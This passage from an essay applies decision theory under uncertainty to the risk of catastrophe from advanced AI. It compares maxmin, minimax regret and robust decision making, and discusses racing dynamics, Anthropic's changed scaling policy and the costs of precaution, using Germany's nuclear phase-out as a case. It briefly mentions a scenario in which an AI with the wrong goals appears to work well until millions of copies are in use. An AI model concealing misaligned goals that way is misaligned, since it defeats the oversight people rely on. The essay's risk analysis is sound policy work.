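The 29% average risk in the running example depends on giving the three models equal weight. If three teams had published versions of the high model and each version counted separately, equal weights would raise the average to about 43%, and the safe path would be the better choice. People who can't agree on the weights may refuse to average and look for a rule that uses the whole range from 2% to 65%.

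### Known and unknown odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. An insurer can price fire insurance from the records of thousands of similar houses, but no such records exist for a technology that nobody has built.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies this distinction to AI. In his model, AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards fail: a technical limit on AI's power, a ban on further research, alignment, and human oversight. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. But there may be safeguards that nobody has thought of. Four more, with the same chance of failure, would lower the probability to 0.39%. Since nobody knows how many safeguards there are, Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for either a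 single probability or a range.

That conclusion seems too strong, because someone with no range at all would have to find a risk of one in a trillion as believable as one of 99%, and hardly anyone does. Grossi is more persuasive about why the figures are fragile. For example, a failed ban might leave people with outdated methods for controlling AI, so trying to add one safeguard could weaken another.

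With ordinary Knightian uncertainty, people can at least list what might happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that people can't do even that with the most advanced AI. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one government exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The proposed process would produce better-informed ranges for likelihood and cost, but people would still have to choose between paths while those ranges were wide.

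In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg used a bet to show that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You name a colour, draw a ball from either urn, and win $100 if it is the colour you named. Many people prefer the urn with known contents, whichever colour they bet on.

Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red seems to think that fewer than half the balls in the second are red. If she also prefers the first urn when betting on black, she seems to think that fewer than half the balls in the second are black. Both can't be true, so no single probability can explain her choices. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and they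 disagree about whether it is a mistake.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, argued that disliking unknown odds is a mistake. If an urn holds an unknown mix of two colours and you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, your chance of winning is exactly 50%. This is a good answer to Ellsberg's puzzle, but it works only because you can bet on either colour. Society has no comparable way to bet on a catastrophe and collect the winnings afterwards, so a dislike of unknown odds is easier to defend in that case.

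Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to averaging for a different reason. Analysts who place a probability distribution over rival assumptions often have little credible basis for it, and the precise answer can mislead them and their readers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a similar worry by pointing out that the probabilities used in risk management are often rough and contested. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to draw on. If doing nothing is an option, people have to use whatever evidence they have.

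Both points can be right. A person can take rough estimates seriously without pretending that they justify one exact number.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Precise estimates can also be less informative than they look. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is really the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. Then

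P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's estimate. The exact size of that estimate hardly matters, because the probability of catastrophe would still be about one in a million if that estimate were one in a trillion.

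One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction. The flaw may be in the calculation, the model of the particular case, or the theory behind it. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their model neglected a contribution from lithium-7.

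Similar doubts apply to the safety arguments for particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists estimated a yearly risk of less than two in a billion that it would create a form of matter that could turn the whole planet into more of itself. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times their estimate of the risk.

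The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they still put the yearly risk below one in a trillion. The case shows that experts can miss a serious flaw in a safety argument, and that such a flaw need not mean the danger is real.

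The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it would produce a black hole. Physicists didn't publish a probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a co-author of the main safety analysis spoke of odds below 10^−40. Ord and colleagues ask what would have to be true for the experiment to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the total probability of disaster has to be below about 1.5 × 10^−7. Even if the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted further analysis before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

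The 0.15% is less demanding than it sounds, because most flawed safety arguments are about things that are in fact safe. The physicists had also given several arguments, each of which would still work if the others failed. They expected any black hole to evaporate at once. If it didn't, it probably couldn't shed its electric charge, which it would have to do to be dangerous in the way critics feared. If both arguments were wrong, cosmic rays should already have created black holes that destroyed dense stars, but astronomers can still see those stars. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because a single mistake is less likely to matter when the arguments are independent.

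Some people worried that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The paper answers that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. It also applies its method to its own argument, concluding that even a reader who thinks the argument has a 90% chance of being wrong should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

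For estimates as high as those for AI, doubt about the model matters much less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each model in the running example is unsound, and that you would fall back on a risk estimate of 29% if it were. The low estimate rises from 2% to 4.7%, the high one falls from 65% to 61.4%, and the average stays at 29%. If your fallback were 60% instead, the high estimate would hardly change. A commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, an essay about how forecasters should report such doubts, similarly argues that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if you have other reasons to expect a good outcome.

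### Using the range to choose

Before comparing rules, it makes sense to discard any option that is never better than some alternative and is worse than it under at least one model. Dominitz and Manski report near-universal agreement on this step. In the running example it removes neither path, since each is better under at least one model. It would remove the risky path without safety measures if society could add free measures that lowered the risk. No rule for choosing among the remaining options is best in every situation.

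The most cautious of the well-known rules is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. A person who follows it works out each option's expected value under every model she considers credible, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The risky path's lowest value is 35, under the high model, while the safe path is worth 60 under all three, so she takes the safe path. The rule also fits the choices in Ellsberg's puzzle. If the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls, a bet on either colour is worth $30 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the known urn.

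The low and middle models have no effect on this choice. She would still take the safe path if both put the risk at zero. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, says that decisions based on the worst case are often too conservative. The rule also doesn't specify which models are credible enough to include, so a single alarming model can determine the choice if its supporters get it onto the list.

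Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, in which the person gives some weight *w* to the worst case and the rest to the best. For the risky path, this gives

35*w* + 98(1 − *w*) = 98 − 63*w*.

The result is above 60 if *w* is less than 38/63, or about 60%. A person would therefore take the risky path if she gave the worst case half the weight, but the safe one if she gave it 70%. The weight expresses how pessimistic she wants to be, so she cannot determine it by researching AI.

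Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what an option delivers and what the best available option would have delivered in the same circumstances. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with the worst-case rule, although the two rules select the same option only in special cases.

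In the running example, the answer depends on whether "circumstances" means the model that is correct or what eventually happens.

| Circumstances | Regret after choosing the safe path | Regret after choosing the risky path |
|---|---|---|
| Low model is correct | 38 | 0 |
| Middle model is correct | 20 | 0 |
| High model is correct | 0 | 25 |
| **Largest regret across models** | **38** | **25** |
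| The risky path would succeed | 40 | 0 |
| The risky path would end in catastrophe | 0 | 60 |
| **Largest regret across outcomes** | **40** | **60** |

Across models, the risky path has the smaller maximum regret. Across outcomes, the safe path does.

A result in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) explains the reversal. When one policy has a known value and the other's value could be anywhere between two limits, minimax regret leads to the same choice as valuing the uncertain policy at the midpoint. Under the three models, the risky path is worth between 35 and 98, and the midpoint of 66.5 is higher than the safer path's 60. The risky path's final outcomes are worth 0 and 100, and their midpoint of 50 is lower than 60. Comparing models therefore amounts to assuming a 33.5% chance of catastrophe, while comparing outcomes amounts to assuming 50%.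 The break-even risk is 40%, which lies between the two.

Comparing outcomes ignores the models' probability estimates, so it would favour the safe path even if the risk were one in a million in all three models. This makes sense only for someone who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and comparing models would give her the same answer. Someone who believes the risk is between 2% and 65% should therefore compare models.

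She needs to be confident in both the low and high estimates, though. If the high model put the risk at 80%, the midpoint would be 41% and the safe path would win. The middle model has no influence, even though it may have the best evidence behind it. The safe path would also win if catastrophe were worth −100 instead of zero. The risky path would then be worth −30 under the high model, so its maximum regret would be 90, against 36 for the safe path.

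Minimax regret can also change its ranking of two options when a third appears. Suppose society discovers an alternative worth 90 under the high model and nothing under the others. Its maximum regret is 98, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best result available under the high model from 60 to 90, which increases the risky path's regret there from 25 to 55. The safe path now has the smallest maximum regret, although neither path has changed. Many people find it strange that an option they would reject can affect the choice between the other two.

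The rule is more attractive when people can divide their effort between the paths. If value were proportional to the share put into each path, putting about 60% into the risky one would limit regret to 15, whichever model was correct. A country can divide its energy budget this way, but a partial stake in superintelligence may be impossible, which is also a problem for Kelly bets.

### When planning for the worst makes sense

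In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which the philosopher John Rawls had used in his theory of justice. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York.

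This objection is decisive against ignoring probabilities altogether, but it has much less force against Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which ranks options by their expected value under the worst credible model, not by their worst outcome. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 60 and death zero. If the most pessimistic credible model puts the chance of a crash at one in 100,000, the Chicago job still has an expected value of 99.999. With AI, the risk under the worst credible model is large enough to matter under almost any rule.

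In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is often foolish but argues that it is reasonable when four conditions hold. He takes three from Rawls and adds a fourth, that the threats be realistic.

| Gardiner's condition | Running example |
|---|---|
| People lack reliable information about probabilities | Partly met: no single figure is defensible, but people still have a range |
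| They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Not met: success is worth two thirds more than the safe path |
| The other options have unacceptable outcomes | Met |
| The outcomes under consideration are realistic | Met, if the models are credible |

The principle does not apply to Harsanyi's traveller, because she has good statistics on air crashes and cares a great deal about the better job. It does not apply to the running example either, because the extra 40 units are too large to dismiss.

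Whether people should care about the extra gains from AI depends on what those gains are. In Jones's model with a *γ* of 2, even infinite consumption adds little to the value of a year of life, so someone who expects AI mainly to make rich countries richer could reasonably say that she doesn't need the extra gains. It would not be reasonable for a person with an incurable disease to say this if he expects AI to find the cure.

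When the extra gains are small, the safe path usually has the higher expected value too. If success were worth 63 instead of 100, the break-even risk would fall from 40% to about 5%. The safe path would then have the higher expected value under the middle and high models, and under the average of all three. Gardiner's principle would still be useful to people who couldn't agree on any weights, because they could choose the safe path without settling whether the risk was 20% or 65%. The two approaches would lead to different choices mainly if the risk was probably below 5%.

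The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that regulators should take special measures against a catastrophic risk even when they can't estimate its probability, provided they also consider the cost of those measures and any catastrophes the measures might cause. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, he calls the worst-case rule a bad one for regulation in general but allows that it may make sense under Knightian uncertainty. He thinks the hardest cases are those where avoiding a danger also means giving up an uncertain chance of enormous benefits. Advanced AI is such a case, so his principle gives a strong reason to take precautions but a much weaker one to give up the technology.

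The same gap affects precaution in law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) classes extinction from AI as a risk whose existence scientists dispute, and argues that the precautionary principle in international law could in theory require governments to regulate it. Opponents of regulation cite that dispute as a reason not to act. Under the precautionary principle, governments may act before the dispute is resolved, but the principle does not settle how much they should give up for safety.

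### Plans that do acceptably under many models

The rules so far start with a fixed list of options. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, is partly a way to find better ones. Its aim, according to Lempert (2025) in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. People who disagree about which future is likely can still take part, since nobody has to accept anyone else's forecast. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust.

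Suppose society wants a plan worth at least 50 under each of the three models. The risky path fails because it is worth only 35 under the high model. Analysts might suggest starting down it but turning back if signs appear that the high model is right. If the signs are reliable and watching for them lowers the plan's value by 5, the new plan is worth 93, 75 and 55. It meets the target under every model, and its regret is never more than 5. Like the earlier plan that relied on signs of early arrival, it works only if the signs appear in time, and the method is meant for testing plans against futures in which they don't.

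In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models from published accounts of population and economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. They found the best policy under each model, then tested all 100 policies under every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximised average welfare, with all models weighted equally, reached net zero nearly 30 years later.

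Under the policy with the smallest maximum regret, peak warming averaged 2.2°C across the models and never exceeded 2.6°C. Across all the policies, it averaged 2.6°C and reached 5°C in the worst case. Each figure is already an average over many runs of one model, so individual runs could be hotter. The rule led to fast cuts because emitting too much carbon caused more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about 15 times as high. The worst cases were mostly those in which warming permanently slowed economic growth.

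In the running example, the same rule favours the risky path because missing its benefits would be the larger mistake. Minimax regret therefore favours the safer path only when wrongly taking the risky path could lose more than wrongly avoiding it.

Fear of the worst case may explain less of the 30-year difference than it seems to. With equal weights, the option with the lowest average regret also has the highest average value. In the running example, the average regrets are about 19 for the safe path and 8 for the risky one, the same 11-point difference as between their average values of 60 and 71. Yet Rennels and colleagues found that minimising average regret also led to zero emissions in 2050, long before the policy that maximised average welfare. Part of the gap must come from how they measured regret or from choosing among 100 ready-made policies. Their finding about the unequal losses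 from the two mistakes doesn't depend on what caused the gap.

### Applications to AI

Work of this kind on AI has so far relied more on judgement than on simulation. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators at a European think tank considered more than 40 policies against five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own development. They kept 20 that seemed to do well in all five, including paying near-industry salaries to bring AI experts into government and funding basic research on AI safety. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives British officials another five scenarios for testing policies. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using the software for robust decision making to generate thousands of scenarios.

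Policies that pass such tests tend to be useful preparations for any future. A government that hires more experts will be better placed whichever path it takes, but it still has to choose one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) comes closer to ranking priorities. It argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This is sensible advice if options can stay open, but a country that has to decide whether to launch a superintelligent system next month may no longer be able to keep them open.

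*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to the pace of development. A regulator oversees a firm that may know more than it does and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how far the firm can scale up its technology in each period and adjusting the limit as it learns. Whatever the firm privately knows, and for a wide range of motives, society then does at least as well as if the regulator had steered the technology itself. If the firm goes slower than the limit, it has bad news or is waiting for more information, and its caution also benefits everyone else.

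This result protects the regulator against uncertainty about the firm, but not about the technology. The regulator in the model starts with a probability that the technology is harmful and uses it to set the limit, so someone who can't choose between 2% and 65% would still not know how strict to be.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a different unknown, how much protection safety research provides. He asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. In his scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

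Without any safety research, the final system in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If research is as productive as the scenario's central assumption, and the company uses all its computing power for it, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months for all of them. The deadline allows 30 months. The company cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. Even above that level, it also needs time and computing power to develop the AI itself.

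Gan proposes doing safety research first and then following the original development schedule. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can keep pace with that schedule using an eighth of its computers instead of half, which leaves more for safety. At the lowest productivity for which one version of the policy keeps both promises, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two.

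A fall from 75% to 8% would be a very large improvement, but all these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The guarantee also requires a minimum productivity for safety research that regulators can defend, and nobody has measured how much this research reduces the risk of catastrophe. If it might achieve almost nothing, no schedule can guarantee both the limit on risk and the deadline, so the regulator must choose which to give up.

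## How safe is the safe path, and what does it cost?

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that the safe path is certain to yield 60 units. It could be worth less, because other dangers continue while society holds back, a rival may take the risky path anyway, and precautions can themselves kill people. How much each of these matters depends on details that people often leave out.

### Dangers that add up over time

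Suppose a society that avoids the risky path still faces a yearly risk *r* of catastrophe from other causes. Its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*. This background hazard has added up to a one-off risk *p* when 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T* = *p*, which gives

*T* = log(1 − *p*)/log(1 − *r*).

At 0.2% a year, it takes log 0.71/log 0.998, or about 171 years, to reach the running example's mean risk of 29%.

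How much the safe path loses depends on when its 60 units arrive. If they all arrive at the end of the 171 years, the path is worth 60 × 0.71, or about 43. If they arrive evenly over the period, a late catastrophe destroys only the units that have not yet arrived, and the path is worth about 51. The break-even risk rises from 40% to 57% if the units arrive at the end, and to 49% if they arrive evenly.

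Both figures assume that success on the risky path would end the background hazard at once. If the hazard continued at the same rate on either path, it would reduce both values by the same proportion, and the break-even risk would stay at 40%. So anyone who favours the risky path because the world is already dangerous has to explain how success would make it safer. For AI, the usual explanation is that a superintelligence with the right goals could prevent wars and pandemics.

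*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the distinction between state risks and transition risks from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in some condition, such as having nuclear weapons or no defence against asteroids, and it accumulates for as long as society stays in that condition. A transition risk comes from making a change, such as launching the first superintelligence, and society faces it once. For the heart patient, the disease is a state risk and the operation is a transition risk.

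McAleese, using figures from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at one in 1,000 per century, and the same for climate change. All natural causes together add one in 10,000. His total for state risks is only 0.003% a year. Transitions to other new technologies, especially those that would let people engineer pandemics, are much more dangerous, with a total risk of about 8% this century.

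| Background hazard | Yearly risk | Years until the total reaches 29% |
|---|---|---|
| State risks, in McAleese | 0.003% | 11,400 |
| Other new technologies, spread evenly over the century | 0.08% | 410 |
| Running example | 0.2% | 171 |
| A much more dangerous world | 1% | 34 |

The 0.2% in the example is therefore more pessimistic than McAleese's estimates. But his figures are rough judgements, and they cover only disasters that permanently destroy humanity's prospects, which might exclude a nuclear war that killed a billion people.

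A society that stops only AI still faces the risks from other new technologies. If it stops them all, it avoids those transitions but stays exposed to its present state risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner modelled this in 2024, in work that Goff (2025) summarises. In one version the yearly hazard *δ* depends only on the level of technology *A*. The accumulated hazard is then

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/*s*(*A*) d*A*,

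where *s* is the speed of progress at each level, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, so it halves *X*. For example, a century at a level with a 0.2% yearly risk carries a total risk of 18%, while 50 years there carries 9.5%. A society that stayed at that level forever would eventually be destroyed.

Goff reports that risk in the model may rise to a peak and then decline, perhaps to zero, which would give a society that keeps advancing a real chance of surviving indefinitely. This is an argument against stopping permanently at a dangerous level, but a much weaker one for rushing into superintelligence, because moving faster doesn't reduce the risk from the transition itself and may leave less time to prepare for it.

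### When a rival takes the risky path

Suppose that if you take the safe path, there is a 50% chance that a rival takes the risky one. The rival's attempt would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, and everyone would share the result. That attempt is worth 50, so the safe path is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55, and your break-even risk rises from 40% to 45%.

That is a small change for such a popular argument, and it affects only someone who puts her own risk between 40% and 45%. She should go ahead with or without a rival if her risk is lower, and hold back if it is higher, even though the rival may go ahead.

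Rivalry matters more if catastrophe is much worse than nothing. If catastrophe is worth −100, the rival's attempt is worth zero, which lowers the value of the safe path from a certain 60 to 30. The break-even risk then rises from 20% to 35%. At the mean risk of 29%, the risky path is worth 42, so rivalry makes it the better choice.

These figures assume that going first stops the rival. Suppose instead that your choice doesn't affect the rival's chance of going ahead, and that the two risks are independent. If catastrophe is again valued at zero, going ahead is worth 71 if the rival stays out and 35.5 if it doesn't, which averages about 53, compared with 55 for holding back. A company that can't prevent its rivals from building superintelligence may therefore make things worse by joining them, even if it is the most careful of the group.

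The argument also holds only if the rival is more dangerous than you are. If your own attempt also carries a 50% risk, it is worth 50 and holding back is better. Every company can believe that its competitors are more careless, but they can't all be right.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. The comparison requires the winner to gain something that the loser doesn't. Suppose racing brings a 50% risk of catastrophe, whether one company races or both do. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 140 and the other company gets 40. Each company's expected value is then as follows.

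| The other company | Value of holding back | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 60 | 70 |
| Races | 20 | 45 |

Racing is better in both rows, yet if both companies race, each gets 45 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. If the benefits of success were shared equally, at 100 each, a company that raced alone would get only 50. It would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

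The two cases call for different remedies. When benefits are shared, inspections that let each company see what the others are doing may be enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company will race even if it knows its rival has stopped, so someone has to penalize companies that race. The real situation is probably a mixture of the two. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists global competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a slowdown, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But the companies also share an interest in avoiding extinction, which would end their profits too.

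### Anthropic's change of policy

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed it to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place first. That commitment applied whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, replaced it with promises that depend on what other companies do.

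Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In February, "highly capable" meant roughly that a model could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The obligation to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk.

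The company's reason is the same as in the example. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

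Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Another problem is that the lead clause requires a pause when pausing would hurt the company least, and lapses in a close race, when everyone has the strongest reason to cut corners.

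Anthropic may be right that a company under enough pressure would have abandoned the old promise anyway. But an unconditional promise to stop can also give rivals less reason to hurry. In the example, if your restraint lowered the chance of a rival going ahead from 50% to 20%, the safe path would be worth 58 instead of 55. The clause about matching careful competitors keeps some of this effect, but only if companies can check each other's claims.

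The policy hasn't prevented Anthropic from pausing on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the time to strengthen safeguards and has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up some of the lost time. A leading company can evidently withstand a six-week delay, but this is weak evidence about whether it could withstand a year.

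### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason, also given in Anthropic's policy, is that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

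The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thinks so many people could sign the letter because they had to agree only that the option should exist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The signatories were only about 4% of the staff at those two companies and Google, though they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the letter played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

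In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), state lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws called on the companies to work together. They said coordinated efforts to slow development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The running example gives a rough idea of what such tools are worth. An agreement that removed the 50% chance that a rival goes ahead would raise the value of the safe path from 55 to 60, or from 30 to 60 if catastrophe is worth −100. A society set on the safe path should therefore be willing to give up to 5 units of value for the agreement in the first case and up to 30 in the second.

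The safer path can also restrict political freedom. Bostrom has argued that if technologies would let almost anyone destroy civilisation, preventing this would require every state to keep its citizens under continuous surveillance. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that, on this reasoning, even a small chance that such technologies exist could justify strict political control. Limiting advanced AI requires less intrusion as long as companies have to train it in huge data centres, which inspectors can find. McAleese warns that cheaper hardware would let many more groups build a superintelligence, in the worst case on a personal computer. Inspections that began with a few companies might then have to extend to everyone.

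Some people also doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposed rules "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. They include independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Congress had passed no new law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal. So governments would still have to create a coordinated slowdown before anyone could choose it.

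### Deaths from closing nuclear plants

Closing nuclear plants is the best-studied case of a precaution that probably killed people. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. Until then, nuclear plants had produced about a quarter of its electricity.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of the first ten reactor closures between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of electricity production, demand, prices and weather to predict how much each power plant would have produced with and without the phase-out. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The researchers then estimated how much extra pollution the coal plants emitted and how many people it killed.

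Jarvis and his co-authors first put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by local air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes a summary that puts the toll at 1,100 deaths a year. In the published version (Jarvis et al., 2022), they lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so 1,100 may be too high, though most of the cost still comes from deaths.

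Whether the closures were a mistake depends on the risk they removed. Suppose a serious accident would cost €500 billion. At the published estimates, closing the plants was worthwhile only if they would otherwise have had such an accident at least once every 60 to 170 years on average. The researchers think policymakers could justify the phase-out only by considerably overestimating the danger. But more than 81% of Germans surveyed in 2015 supported it.

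The death estimates depend on a prediction of what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Germany's coal plants produced roughly as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, so the extra deaths come from coal that the model predicts Germany would otherwise have stopped burning. The estimates are also specific to Germany in that period. German renewable capacity more than doubled over those years, and a country that can replace its reactors with wind and solar power will lose far fewer lives by closing them.

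In Japan, the harm came partly through prices. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, which found that the loss of nuclear power after Fukushima made electricity more expensive, so people used less energy and considerably more of them died in very cold weather. Heating subsidies might have prevented some of these deaths, so the deaths were partly a result of how the government handled the closures.

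The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that people who now want to stop AI may be making the same mistake as the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Those activists were certain that they were saving the world, he writes, but by making nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, they increased reliance on fossil fuels and helped to cause the climate crisis.

Scott Alexander quotes this argument in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, and agrees with it about nuclear power. He thinks one or two more Chernobyls would have been worth accepting to save the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. Society can recover from a nuclear accident, and most technologies fail in limited and predictable ways, but an AI with the wrong goals might appear to work well until millions of copies were in use. He adds that people can judge a technology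 by what they know about it, even if caution was a mistake in most earlier cases.

The numbers support Alexander. A 2% chance of everyone dying would kill as many Germans, on average, as about 1,500 years of Germany's nuclear phase-out at 1,100 deaths a year. Someone who believes even the most optimistic of the three models can therefore accept everything Aaronson says about nuclear power and still want to stop AI. His history is still a good reason to check what harm the safe path would do, because its victims may be hard to see, just as nobody can identify the individual Germans killed by the extra coal smoke. Forgoing AI might also lead to far more deaths than forgoing nuclear power, if AI would have cured common diseases.

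### Safe paths for AI

People who want a safer path for AI have proposed very different things, and these would not all be worth 60.

| Proposal | What people give up | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on superintelligence | Whatever only superintelligence could provide | Governments lift it, or someone breaks it |
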